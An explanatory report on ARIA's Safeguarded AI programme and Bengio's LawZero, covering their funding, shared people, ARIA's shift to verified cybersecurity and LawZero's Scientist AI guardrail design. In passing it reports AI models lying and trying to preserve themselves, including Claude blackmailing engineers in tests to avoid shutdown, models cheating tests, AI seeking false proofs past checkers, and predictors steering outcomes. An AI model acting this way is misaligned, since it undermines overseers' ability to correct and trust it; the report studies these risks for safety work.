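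ARIA has not named the Phase 1 teams on its programme pages. In June 2025, Dalrymple's team wrote that it had funded "a handful of teams", and ARIA's archive of calls for the programme lists only the maximum number, five. Those pages therefore don't show how many teams there were or whether any planned to build on Bengio's work.

### Is Bengio still Scientific Director?

Bengio was still Scientific Director in April 2025, and the offer of meetings implies that ARIA expected him to continue through that summer. ARIA did not say in its announcement how long the post would last, and its programme pages give no end date.

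By late November 2026, ARIA's programme page listed Dalrymple as Technical Advisor, along with three other people, and did not list Bengio. That is only weak evidence that he had left, because the list also omitted Ammann, who was running the programme. The same page explained at some length how Ammann took over from Dalrymple but did not mention the post of Scientific Director.

In August 2024, ARIA said Bengio would focus on two areas, machine learning and applications. It cancelled the machine learning area in November 2025 and turned applications towards cybersecurity in 2026, so even if he kept the title, little of the job ARIA had described remained.

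## Why was LawZero a separate organisation, and which people and funders did the two share?

LawZero was separate from Safeguarded AI because it grew out of Bengio's own research in Montreal, which had never been part of that programme. He made it a nonprofit to protect its work from commercial and political pressure. The two shared several co-authors, but Bengio is the only person known to have held a formal post in both. British public money paid for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, while philanthropists, and later the Canadian and German governments, funded LawZero. Safeguarded AI is not known to have given LawZero a grant. However, ARIA helped fund a separate British fund that gave LawZero a grant in February 2026, so a little of ARIA's money may have reached it that way.

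### Bengio's reasons

Bengio announced LawZero on 3 June 2025, ten months after ARIA named him Scientific Director. In *Introducing LawZero*, he wrote that he was responding to evidence that leading AI models had begun to lie, cheat, hack and try to preserve themselves. In a well-known example described in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, 2026), Anthropic's Claude model tried in some of the company's tests to blackmail the engineers overseeing it to avoid being shut down.

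He also wanted researchers to have a place to work that put safety before commercial success. He told Goldman that many leaders of the big AI companies shared his worries but believed they had to stay at the frontier to do any good. He attributed this belief to "motivated cognition", in which people avoid thoughts that threaten their self-image. He said he had avoided such thoughts about his own research until he began to wonder whether his children would have a future.

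These complaints are about AI companies, and none applies to ARIA. LawZero quoted Bengio describing the organisation as the result of "the new scientific direction I undertook in 2023", which was before Safeguarded AI existed. There is no sign of a quarrel between Bengio and Dalrymple, and ARIA was still offering applicants meetings with Bengio that summer.

LawZero said its nonprofit form would keep it "insulated from market and government pressures". Having no shareholders who expect a return helps protect it from market pressure, but the form gives less protection from governments, because a nonprofit can come to depend on a government grant just as a university can.

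### The first $35m

LawZero started with more than 15 researchers. Mila, the Quebec AI institute Bengio founded, incubated it and remained its operating partner. Bloomberg Law's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025) reported $30m in initial backing.

LawZero named five donors without saying how much each had given:

- the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI
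- Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype
- Open Philanthropy, a large American funder of AI safety research, since renamed Coefficient Giving
- Schmidt Sciences, one of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organisations
- the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money for many individual donors, so its name doesn't show whose money this was

Tallinn, who helped fund Scientist AI, co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Max Tegmark, an author of the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI. That paper called for AI to come with quantitative guarantees.

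On 25 August 2025, LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation for work on safety benchmarks and algorithms. It did not give the amount, but said the grant brought its total funding to more than $35m. If the launch figure was still accurate, the foundation probably gave about $5m or less.

By then Sam Ramadori, who had run the Montreal company BrainBox AI, was LawZero's Co-President and Executive Director, and Bengio was Co-President and Scientific Director. The staff had grown to roughly 30 by February 2026.

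### A board, then two governments

LawZero announced a board and an advisory council in January 2026. Bengio told Goldman that LawZero would face decisions that were "not just technical", such as whom to work with and how to share its results. He said even a safe method could become "a tool of domination" in the wrong hands, and he wanted the board to keep the work tied to democracy and human rights.

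LawZero's *Rt. Hon. Dame Jacinda Ardern, Former Prime Minister of New Zealand* (2026) lists the six board members. Maria Eitel, founder of the Nike Foundation, chairs the board. The other members are Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Mila's chief executive Valérie Pisano, the former Rolls-Royce chief executive Sir John Rose, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Ardern joined Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden, on the unpaid advisory council.

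Two of the six board members, Bengio and Pisano, also have roles at Mila. Only Bengio is known to have had a role at ARIA. The other four, Eitel, Harari, Rose and Cuéllar, are prominent people from outside AI research, which suits a board that has to decide who gets to use a technology. They would find it harder to judge whether the technology works, and presumably rely on Bengio and his advisers for that.

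The board and council's priorities for 2026 included fundraising and a plan for getting enough computing power. In February, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero, as The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* reported. Canada and Germany named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation that same month, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026).

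LawZero gained backing from Canada and Germany on 16 September 2026. LawZero (2026) called it a commitment of "up to" C$300m, though some coverage described the full amount as secured. The full amount would be about six times what LawZero had raised by August 2025 and well over twice Safeguarded AI's £59m budget. According to *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026), LawZero planned to hire more researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up dedicated computing in Canada with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C.

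This makes the promise of insulation from governments much harder to keep. Solomon said the investment would help ensure that the next generation of AI was built "on Canadian terms", whereas LawZero describes AI as a global public good. These aims may never conflict, but if they do, for example over whether to share a model with a country that Canada distrusts, LawZero's largest known backers will have a strong interest in the decision. LawZero has some protection because two governments are involved and its board includes no serving ministers or officials.

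### Could LawZero have run ARIA's machine-learning work?

In some ways LawZero was the kind of organisation ARIA was looking for in 2025. It was a nonprofit with leading machine-learning researchers, and Bengio later gave much the same reason for its board as ARIA had given for wanting a board.

LawZero was in Montreal, which was an obvious obstacle because ARIA's rules called for a British nonprofit. Tech Nation's job board carried the call and did not list foreign nonprofits among the eligible candidates, but ARIA's own call was broader and was open to "existing entities looking to create a new affiliated non-profit entity". LawZero could perhaps have set up a British affiliate, and its plan for a Berlin office shows that it was willing to open abroad.

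LawZero's purpose was a bigger problem, because the single grant covered the whole machine-learning agenda. As well as building the risk estimator, LawZero would have had to train goal-seeking controllers, the opposite of Scientist AI. An affiliate could have hired other people to train the controllers, but then most of its work would have had little to do with why Bengio founded LawZero.

The timing was also poor, because applications closed on 1 October 2025, when LawZero was four months old and had not yet announced its board. If LawZero had applied, Bengio would have had to stop advising the other teams, or at least tell them that he was now competing with them.

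LawZero also did not need ARIA's money to get started. Its first $30m was worth about £22m at the time, roughly as much as ARIA's grant and the minimum outside pledges combined. Bengio had raised it without having to move to Britain or take on work he had not chosen. The grant would still have increased his budget substantially.

Neither ARIA nor LawZero appears to have said publicly whether LawZero considered a bid. A bid seems unlikely given the mismatch in purpose and Bengio's role as an adviser, though the rules probably allowed one.

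### The people in common

The table lists jobs, grants, advice and co-authorship separately because a grant-holder and a co-author have different ties to an organisation. "Joint paper" means the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI, and "harm-bound paper" means the paper from Bengio's group about when an AI's action is too risky to allow.

| Person | Link to ARIA's programme | Link to LawZero or Bengio's research |
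|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Advice: Scientific Director from August 2024 | Job: founder, co-president and board member |
| Nora Ammann | Job: Technical Specialist, later Programme Director | Co-authorship: joint paper |
| Alessandro Abate | Grant: leads an Oxford project on certifying AI agents | Co-authorship: joint paper |
| Sam Staton | Grant: leads an Oxford project on the mathematics of probability | Indirect: has published with Younesse Kaddar |
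| Younesse Kaddar | Indirect: has published with Staton | Co-authorship: harm-bound paper |
| Damiano Fornasiere | None known | Co-authorship: harm-bound paper and later research at LawZero |
| Matt MacDermott | None known | Co-authorship: harm-bound paper and the 2025 paper proposing Scientist AI |

Abate and Staton each lead one of the 22 theory projects that Dalrymple's programme lists. LawZero is not among the recipients. Abate's project concerns formal certificates for AI agents "in the world", which is close to the centre of Dalrymple's plan. Staton's project uses category theory to reason about probability, so it overlaps with Bengio's work in subject but not in method.

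Kaddar is the most direct link between the harm-bound paper and ARIA's theory teams. He and Staton have written together about probabilistic programming, in which a programmer describes an uncertain process and the computer works out what the evidence implies about it. A language for world models has to do something similar. But this joint work doesn't show that ARIA paid for any of Kaddar's research, or that he took ideas from one group to the other.

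The joint paper is weaker evidence of close collaboration than its number of authors suggests, because it mostly sets out what their existing plans had in common. By contrast, the harm-bound paper required its seven authors, four of them later affiliated with LawZero, to agree on theorems and run an experiment. Fornasiere later wrote with Bengio and others at LawZero about the difference between describing what is and prescribing what ought to be, a central idea in Scientist AI.

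The group that worked most closely with Bengio moved towards LawZero, while Ammann and Abate worked within ARIA's programme. Bengio is the only person in the table known to have had a job, grant or advisory post with both LawZero and the programme.

LawZero's *Team* page also lists outside researchers, apparently as advisers. They include academics at Stanford, Toronto and Montreal, the chief executives of METR and Transluce, which both study the behaviour of AI models, and the Chief Scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. None is listed with a title from ARIA, so by 2026 LawZero's clearest tie to a British public body was with the Institute.

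The two groups had separate staff and budgets, but Bengio was part of both, and their members read each other's work, signed papers together and met at the same workshops.

### Where the money came from

| Who paid | Who received it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| British taxpayers, through ARIA | Teams in Safeguarded AI | £59m planned |
| Philanthropists | LawZero | About $30m by June 2025, over $35m by late August |
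| The Alignment Project, a British-led fund with public and private backers | LawZero | Probably between £50,000 and £1m |
| The Canadian and German governments | LawZero | Up to C$300m, announced in September 2026 |

Because ARIA required outside pledges, its applicants and LawZero may have been competing for the same donors. Fairly few philanthropies support this kind of research, and several had just given to LawZero. None has said that it turned down one in favour of the other. Still, an organisation that did not yet exist would have looked riskier than one Bengio had already launched.

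### The Alignment Project grant

The UK AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project in July 2025 to pay for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The Institute is separate from ARIA, although the same government department is responsible for both. In February 2026 the Institute announced the project's first 60 grants and described three of them, starting with LawZero's.

Fewer than one in thirteen applications for the grants succeeded. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The Institute shortlisted 101 and worked with those applicants on their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals.

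LawZero's project has two parts. The first is a system that tracks where a piece of text came from and how far to trust it. For example, if a forum post claims that a medicine is harmless, the AI should learn that somebody wrote this, without taking it as fact. In the second part, one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.

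LawZero's checking component has to be trained, unlike the small program that checks proof certificates in ARIA's plan. Part of that training is meant to keep the component from developing aims of its own. The grant therefore paid for Bengio's kind of safeguard and did nothing to connect it to the formal tools that ARIA was funding.

The UK AI Security Institute did not say how much LawZero received when it described the project. Its *The Alignment Project* page gives a range of £50,000 to £1m for the 2025 awards, while another of its pages allows for more than £1m in some cases. Sharing £27m equally among 60 projects would give each about £450,000. When the fund opened, the Government of Canada (2025) gave the upper limit as C$1.8m, which is less than 1% of what Canada and Germany later promised. The grant probably mattered to LawZero more as recognition than as income.

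Bengio was on the fund's advisory board from the start. The UK Government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* still listed him there when the Institute announced the grants. LawZero, which received funding, listed the Institute's Chief Scientist on its team page.

That is common in a small field and doesn't show that LawZero's proposal got special treatment. The Institute says its advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus, and does not mention them in its account of how it chose the projects. But that account also omits who the reviewers were and how they handled conflicts of interest, and it does not rule out that Bengio took part in the decision.

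The Institute names ARIA among the fund's original backers but does not give its share. ARIA may have paid from its general budget or another programme rather than from Safeguarded AI's £59m, and some backers may have contributed computing or other help instead of cash. Even if ARIA had paid for an entire £1m grant, that would be less than 2% of the Safeguarded AI budget. The available accounts of the selection don't suggest that ARIA picked the recipient.

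The same uncertainty applies to every other backer. Anthropic supported the fund from the beginning, and OpenAI contributed £5.6m, about a fifth of the total. Bengio had founded LawZero to avoid the race to build AI agents, but its grant may have come partly from two of the companies in that race, unless they reserved their money for other projects.

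## Why did ARIA cancel its machine-learning work and turn to cybersecurity?

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area because Dalrymple expected that ordinary commercial models would soon do much of what he had planned to pay a specialist team to develop. The £18m went to the tooling area instead. By May 2026, ARIA had also dropped its second round of funding for physical industries and turned its applications work to cybersecurity, because it no longer believed that dangerous AI would remain unavailable to the public. Dalrymple has since been largely right about AI's skill at writing proofs. There is much less evidence that AI can supply good models of the physical world, which the original plan needed just as much.

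### How the search ended

Applications for the £18m grant were due on 1 October 2025. In ARIA's interview of 28 November, Dalrymple said that near the deadline he told Ammann and Ant Rowstron, ARIA's chief technology officer, that he would probably choose nobody. Rowstron asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not thought of that option, but he quickly agreed. Ilan Gur, then chief executive, approved the idea on a call.

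Dalrymple expected to choose nobody because a dedicated team now seemed much less valuable to him, which would have counted against even an excellent proposal. He did not criticise the applicants. The decision was hard on teams that had spent months writing long applications and finding donors. But if he was right about the models, paying a winner for two years of work that AI companies were about to do anyway would have been a worse use of the money.

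### Dalrymple's argument

Dalrymple's argument starts with the speed of AI progress. ARIA illustrated the interview with a graph from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. METR estimates the length of the software tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In March 2025 it estimated that this length had been doubling about every seven months. Dalrymple said that each of the last four or five frontier models had exceeded his expectations, as had METR's measurements. He did not say what figures he had expected, so we can't tell how far off his forecast was.

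In May 2026, Ammann gave a more concrete example in the programme's second thesis. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without help, a task estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks.

Dalrymple concluded from this trend that many of the skills he had wanted the team to develop would "come online soon by default". This is convincing for writing code and proofs, since AI companies have strong commercial reasons to improve at both. It is less convincing for the learned probabilities that Bengio's method requires, because companies have less reason to train a network whose estimates provably approach the correct posterior. Dalrymple did not say which skills he meant. The new thesis still calls for a language that can express probabilities, but it has no area devoted to training a network to estimate them. Bengio's kind of estimator was therefore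 dropped from the programme, though no one at ARIA had publicly argued that it wouldn't work.

Finally, Dalrymple thought the money was better spent on improving the toolkit, which would be useful to every future model, whoever built it, than on a specialised model that might soon be out of date. He also thought AI companies would want to train their models with ARIA's open-source tools, because a model rewarded for passing tests can cheat. For example, a model asked to write a program that sorts lists could store the right answers to the three lists in the test. A proof checker would reject that program, because the proof has to cover every possible list. Models trained with ARIA's tools would also become better at using them.

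ARIA originally planned to keep this training inside a secure nonprofit to prevent misuse, but its new plan leaves the training to commercial companies. Dalrymple didn't discuss this change in the interview, though ARIA had little control to give up if the companies were going to train such models anyway.

### The end of the physical pilots

ARIA first tested applications in fields like energy and medicine. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine British teams took part. A second round was supposed to fund two to four teams to put their systems into use. In a 2026 notice on its programme page, ARIA said it would not hold that round, but that existing projects could run to their planned end and a few exceptionally successful ones might get extensions.

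ARIA wanted the pilots to save money on electricity, but their larger purpose was to demonstrate a safer way of offering powerful AI to the public. An ordinary chat service will attempt almost any request, whereas a gatekeeper service would release only results that had passed a check, such as a proven schedule for a power plant. This demonstration could influence developers who had not yet released their most dangerous models, but it would do little once such models were public, because an attacker could use one without a gatekeeper.

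ARIA said that this had now happened, and that rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dual-use AI can be used for harm as well as good. For example, a model that finds security flaws for a defender will also find them for an attacker. ARIA did not name the models it had in mind, or say whether "openly available" meant free to download or on sale. "Falsified" seems too strong, since the release of some dangerous models doesn't prove that developers will release every later one.

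Ammann gave a related reason in her thesis. She thought a timely international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. This is probably the best argument for the change, because a gatekeeper agreement protects people only if nearly everyone with powerful AI joins it, while secure software makes a water company safer whatever anyone else does.

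The turn to cybersecurity means the programme now addresses a smaller part of the danger from AI. Secure software will not stop somebody from using AI to design a biological virus, or stop an AI from manipulating people. Even within cybersecurity, ARIA's call for proposals of 20 May 2026 excludes attacks that rely on tricking staff, exploiting badly configured systems or tampering with suppliers. It estimates that the remaining attacks, which work purely by sending data to a computer, account for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks.

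### A new director and new numbers

Around the same time, Dalrymple became Technical Advisor and Ammann succeeded him as Programme Director. ARIA said that Dalrymple had decided to change roles after establishing the programme's technical foundations, and that Ammann had in effect already been running it with him. Nothing in the announcement suggests a dispute over cybersecurity, and in November, while still in charge, Dalrymple had proposed a verified firewall as the programme's next demonstration.

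The new direction also suited Kathleen Fisher, who followed Gur as chief executive. She had led HACMS, a research programme that the American defence agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. Its teams built flight software with mathematical proofs of security, including some for a manned helicopter, and expert attackers could not break it. There is no evidence that she ordered the change, and Gur approved the end of the machine-learning search.

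Ammann's thesis renumbered the technical areas, which makes ARIA's documents confusing to read side by side:

| Work | Original label | Label since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Languages and software for models and proofs | TA1, Scaffolding | TA1, Tooling |
| Training AI to use them | TA2, Machine Learning | None; cancelled |
| Trying them out in practice | TA3, Applications | TA2, Applications |

In documents from 2025, "TA2" therefore means the cancelled machine-learning work, while in documents from late 2026 it means applications. The current applications are all new cybersecurity projects.

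ARIA had planned £17.7m for the tooling area's theory, software and interfaces and £5.4m for the first pilots. With the £18m from machine learning and the £22m that ARIA has since awarded for cybersecurity, the total is about £63m, but ARIA still describes the programme as backed by £59m. Either some of the earlier work cost less than planned or some of these sums overlap. ARIA doesn't explain which on the programme page.

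### How a verified firewall would work

Software proofs used to be extremely slow to write. The best-known example is seL4, the small core of an operating system. Verifying its approximately 9,300 lines of code took roughly 27 person-years. Most of that effort went into finding the proof, since a computer can check a finished one mechanically. ARIA hypothesizes that AI agents can now find the proofs.

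Dalrymple suggested a firewall for connections between two points over the internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used private wires for such connections, and many now use the internet, where attackers can reach them. The details of the following example are invented.

A water company's control room sends commands to a distant pump, and a firewall in front of the pump decides which messages get through. The company wants it to forward a message only if the control room has signed it, the command is on a permitted list, and the firewall has not forwarded the same message before. Without the last condition, an attacker could record a genuine "open the valve" command and send it again at night. If s is the sequence of messages received so far and m is the next one, the specification says that for every s and every m:

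Forward(s, m) ⇒ Signed(m) and Permitted(m) and m is not among the messages already forwarded

Testing can't establish this, because even a 100-byte message has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible values, and messages can also arrive in different orders. A proof can cover all of these cases at once.

Suppose the control room numbers its messages, and the firewall stores the highest number it has forwarded and drops any message whose number isn't higher. To prove that no message gets through twice, the AI agents look for an invariant, a statement that stays true whatever happens. Here the invariant is "no forwarded message has a number above the stored one." It is true at the start because the firewall has forwarded nothing. When a message arrives, the firewall either drops it and changes nothing, or forwards it and stores its number, so the invariant stays true. A repeat of a forwarded message therefore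 never has a number above the stored one, and the firewall always drops it.

If the agents' code stores the number in 32 bits, the counter goes back to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, and old messages get through again. Testers would be unlikely to run the code long enough to see this. But the proof fails immediately, because it relies on the remembered number only going up. The checker reports the step that failed, and the agents rewrite the code, perhaps to demand a new key before the counter runs out.

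Many agents can work on different parts of the firewall at once. As in the gatekeeper design, people have to trust only the small proof checker. AI will look hard for mistakes in the checker too, since getting it to accept a false proof is a shortcut to success, so ARIA also invited teams to verify the proof checkers.

People still have to examine the specification, and this one has at least two gaps. A firewall that drops every message satisfies it, so the company must also require that new, valid commands get through. And if a thief steals the control room's signing key, the firewall will forward the thief's commands and still meet the specification. One of the examples in ARIA's call, a system that decides which devices may connect to a private network, therefore includes approving devices, replacing their keys and withdrawing their access.

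The tooling area is meant to make this possible at a much larger scale. Ammann's thesis describes a database in which agents can require a proof before a claim is stored. Each agent has its own copy, so none has to wait for the others, and adding a fact does not force the system to recheck everything. The area's interface teams are supposed to show people the few assumptions and odd cases that need their judgement.

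Ammann also left open a return to physical systems, through what she called neural certificates. For example, if a controller halves a power grid's deviation from its normal frequency at every step, the square of the deviation falls to a quarter each time, which shows that the grid is settling down. For a real grid, finding a quantity that always falls like this is harder than checking it, so engineers would train a neural network to find one and use a small, trusted program to check it.

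### Eight projects and an independent red team

ARIA's May call offered £20m. By late November, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22m, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It also kept the call open, with Innovate UK Business Connect advertising £2.5m to £3.5m per team and a further deadline on 31 October.

Under the plan in the call, teams work in eight-week cycles. They build and verify a component for six weeks, an independent red team attacks it for one week, and in the last week the teams study the results and agree on a new target with ARIA. Setting a new target each cycle means the programme doesn't have to guess now what AI will be able to prove in late 2027, the kind of forecast that had just gone wrong.

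The red team looks for gaps in the specification and for hardware that behaves differently from its description. It has only one week, which is short even for people who have watched the work for the previous six weeks, and real attackers may have years. ARIA partly made up for this by requiring teams to publish their specifications and proofs, so outsiders can keep looking.

### Proofs written by AI

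When ARIA announced the call, the evidence for its hypothesis was good but mixed. A 2025 benchmark tested whether AI models could write code to meet more than 12,000 specifications and prove that it did. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for this purpose, but on only 27% in Lean, which mathematicians use. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann gave an example involving a real program. Earlier in 2026, Lean's developers had used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a very widely used compression library, and prove that compressing and then decompressing a file always gives back the original.

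Much stronger evidence came in September, when Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its AI agents produced in 11 days. The agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group whose members helped build the platform the agents used.

The Fermat proof supports Dalrymple's argument in two ways. First, Anthropic used a general-purpose research model, so the ability to write such proofs arrived without a dedicated team like the one ARIA had planned to fund. Second, nobody needed to read the proof, which was far too long for anyone to read. Lean checked it, and another program confirmed that the theorem it proved was the one in Lean's standard library. This matches ARIA's new division of labour, and the specification was only a line or two long.

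However, the agents were closely following a proof Andrew Wiles completed in the 1990s. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same job, said the result showed a great deal about what formalisation can do but nothing about mathematics. Engineers who want to verify a firewall usually have no such proof to start from.

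Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published on 22 October, is a closer test. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, and found bugs that had escaped notice for years. The proofs concerned compiled code, the form that a computer runs, so they would also cover errors introduced by the compiler. ARIA had named this as a goal in May. A security property is usually much narrower than full correctness, since a program can be safe from intruders and still give wrong answers. Even so, the result makes ARIA's hypothesis look right, at least for components of ordinary software.

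Dalrymple cancelled the machine-learning area because others would soon do its work anyway, and much the same could now be said of ARIA's work on tools for verifying software. If ARIA's first teams started on schedule in September, they had not yet finished their first eight-week cycle when Anthropic published. The Columbia platform already let many agents work on a shared tree of theorems, which is close to part of what the tooling area is building. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* lists several companies doing related work, including Harmonic, whose AI agent fixed bugs in a C library for arithmetic on large numbers and proved that a faster version gave the same results.

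### Proofs and knowledge of the world

ARIA's tools would be harder to replace where the system to be verified includes pipes, patients or weather, because skill at proof helps less there. Everything needed to state Fermat's Last Theorem was already in Lean's library, and no measurement could have changed it. But to find out how badly a particular water pipe has corroded, somebody has to inspect it or estimate its condition from records, because a proof can't reveal this.

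Software lies between these cases, which makes cybersecurity an attractive place to start. The program is a text that can be analysed exactly, and the world model need only describe the machine that runs it. But a precise description of the machine isn't always available. According to ARIA's call, manufacturers often describe a processor's behaviour only in hundreds of pages of ordinary prose, with ambiguities that emerge when two versions of the processor behave differently. Success with firewalls would show that AI can reason reliably about a good world model, but it would be weak evidence that AI can produce one for a hospital or a power grid.

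Ammann partly acknowledges this in her thesis. She wrote that for fields like climate science and epidemiology, where causes are uncertain and the evidence comes in many forms, the aim of verification may have to shift "from correctness to consistency". A consistency check could show that an epidemic model and a hospital model make compatible assumptions about how long patients stay infectious, but both could still be wrong.

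ARIA dropped its plan to train AI specifically to build world models, but it still funds theory work on how to represent them. Its *Funded projects* page lists several active projects on this, including one at Bristol called "Event Structures as World Models". HASH, a software company, leads the programme's work on how people and AI write and review models together. Its founder, Dei Vilkinsons, wrote in May 2026 that the new thesis had "stepped back" from machine learning for world models, and that HASH thought the question still mattered and would keep investing in it.

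For its own pilot, HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in medicine supply chains in order to model those chains. AI could perhaps have conducted the interviews and turned the answers into equations, and general-purpose models may well learn to do this as quickly as they learned to write proofs. But a proof checker can't detect whether the equations leave out a delay that everyone interviewed forgot to mention.

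## How do the technical plans of LawZero and Safeguarded AI now differ?

LawZero wants to train a neural network to give honest probabilities about almost anything, and then use it to judge what other AI systems propose to do. Safeguarded AI now relies on commercial AI agents to write software and proofs about particular systems, and on a small program to check the proofs. The two plans overlap little and could be combined. Their most serious conflict is over goal-directed AI, which Safeguarded AI relies on heavily and Bengio considers the main danger. LawZero has not yet published results from a working Scientist AI, so its plan is further from practical use.

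### The design of February 2025

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues proposed a Scientist AI with two main parts. One generates theories that could explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If patients at one hospital recover unusually fast, the first part might generate the theories that its surgeons are better or that it admits healthier people. The second part would weigh both theories to estimate how a new patient would do there.

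They thought Scientist AI could help researchers make discoveries, block dangerous actions by AI agents, and help people work out how to build even smarter AI safely. They considered it particularly dangerous to use agents for this last job, because an agent with hidden goals could pass them on to its successor.

The Scientist AI proposal includes a training objective that doesn't depend on the system's interactions with the world, which is meant to keep the system from acquiring goals. It also suggests limiting the system to counterfactual questions, such as what a share price would be tomorrow if nobody read the forecast. A forecaster who answers that question gains nothing by choosing a figure that would move the price.

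LawZero has since described agency as a mixture of intelligence, goals and affordances (the actions open to a system). It wants to increase intelligence while limiting goals and affordances.

### Separating what people say from what is true

An ordinary language model learns to continue text written by people, including people who lie, flatter or fear death. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the 2026 paper that sets out LawZero's current method, Bengio and colleagues argue that a model can pick up human drives this way. They therefore propose rewriting the data before training, a step they call contextualisation. The rewritten data presents measurements, program outputs and proven theorems as facts, and almost everything else as a record that somebody said it.

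In one example, the training data would record only that the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. Whether the Earth really accelerates upward becomes a hidden variable, and the network, called the Predictor, has to estimate its probability.

A second network, the Explainer, suggests hidden statements that might account for a record. Whenever somebody makes a claim, one suggestion must be that the claim is true. Suppose ten websites say that a herbal tea cures insomnia. The tea may work, or its manufacturer may have paid for all ten pages. The Predictor gives each explanation a probability, so it has to estimate whether the tea works as well as predict what people write.

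Bengio and colleagues expect the truth to be a good explanation in most cases, because a single fact can account for what many people say in many places. They list this as an assumption. It is plausible for well-studied subjects and looks weakest where nearly everyone has copied the same mistake. They suggest testing the Predictor by asking about a claim in different words and languages. These tests would catch inconsistent answers but could miss a shared mistake that is consistent across wordings and languages.

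LawZero's plan is expensive because it would not start from an existing language model. LawZero also suggests a cheaper experiment, in which researchers would retrain such a model by the new method to see whether it becomes safer or reasons better. It argues that the Predictor need not be less capable than an ordinary model, because contextualised data keep all the information an ordinary model learns from. LawZero has not tested this, and the argument assumes the same amount of data and computing as for an ordinary model, so LawZero would have to match companies that have far more money.

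### Training without a stake in the outcome

A predictor could also acquire goals by learning to make its own predictions come true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer on Brazil's World Cup team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. LawZero's remedy is *consequence-invariance*, meaning that training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers.

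The Predictor trains on a fixed dataset. If a forecast causes a panic after release, developers may add the panic to the data for a later version, as an ordinary event to explain, but they must not use it to choose between versions of the current Predictor. This rule could be hard to follow. If version 3 causes trouble and the developers keep adjusting the training until version 4 does not, consequences have shaped the Predictor even though the training code never rewarded it for them.

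The 2026 paper illustrates the idea with a number that moves up or down one step at a time, in a direction that a published forecast can influence. Up and down are otherwise exact mirror images. A consequence-invariant predictor must treat them alike, so if its forecasts push the number upward at +3, they must push it downward at −3. It therefore can't steer the number to +7 from every starting point, since that would require an upward push at both +3 and −3. But it could still steer the number to zero, because pushing towards the middle from both sides is symmetrical. The paper acknowledges this gap and leaves open how much protection symmetry offers in the real world, where few things have an exact mirror image.

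### The guardrail

In LawZero's plan, the Predictor only gives probabilities. Separate code, the Scaffold, determines how to use them, and the plan calls for its rules to be written down and open to audit. Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability of a harmful event if the answer is released and the probability if it is withheld.

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a recipe would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would and a 30% chance of harm if the user learns this figure, so the Scaffold withholds the answer.

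The rule in the paper compares odds. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, releasing it would raise the odds of harm from 1:99 to 3:7, a factor of about 42. A rule based on odds is strict about rare harms and lenient where harm is already likely. With a limit of a 10% increase in the odds, it would block an answer that raised a risk from 1 to 2 in 100,000, unless the designers treat all such tiny risks as equal. It would allow an answer that raised a risk from 50% to 52%, although this adds far more risk.

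This guardrail also differs from the rule that Bengio's group proposed in 2024, which was triggered if a single plausible theory predicted harm. The new one uses the Predictor's overall probability of harm, which averages over theories and so can be low even when one plausible theory predicts harm. The designers would have to compensate with a stricter limit.

### A bound on training a dangerous predictor

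The 2024 bound assumed honest estimates. The 2026 theorem concerns the chance that training produces a predictor whose estimates are dangerously wrong. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the odds of a chosen harm by more than a set amount, compared with giving no answers. Since nobody knows the true odds, the definition uses the exact posterior to measure the increase.

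They sort all possible predictors into bands according to their training loss, a score for how far their answers are from the posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C the most by which training can multiply that share. Then, at every step of training:

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

No band can have a dangerous share above C × R, so the overall share can't be above it either. If R were one in a trillion and C were a million, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

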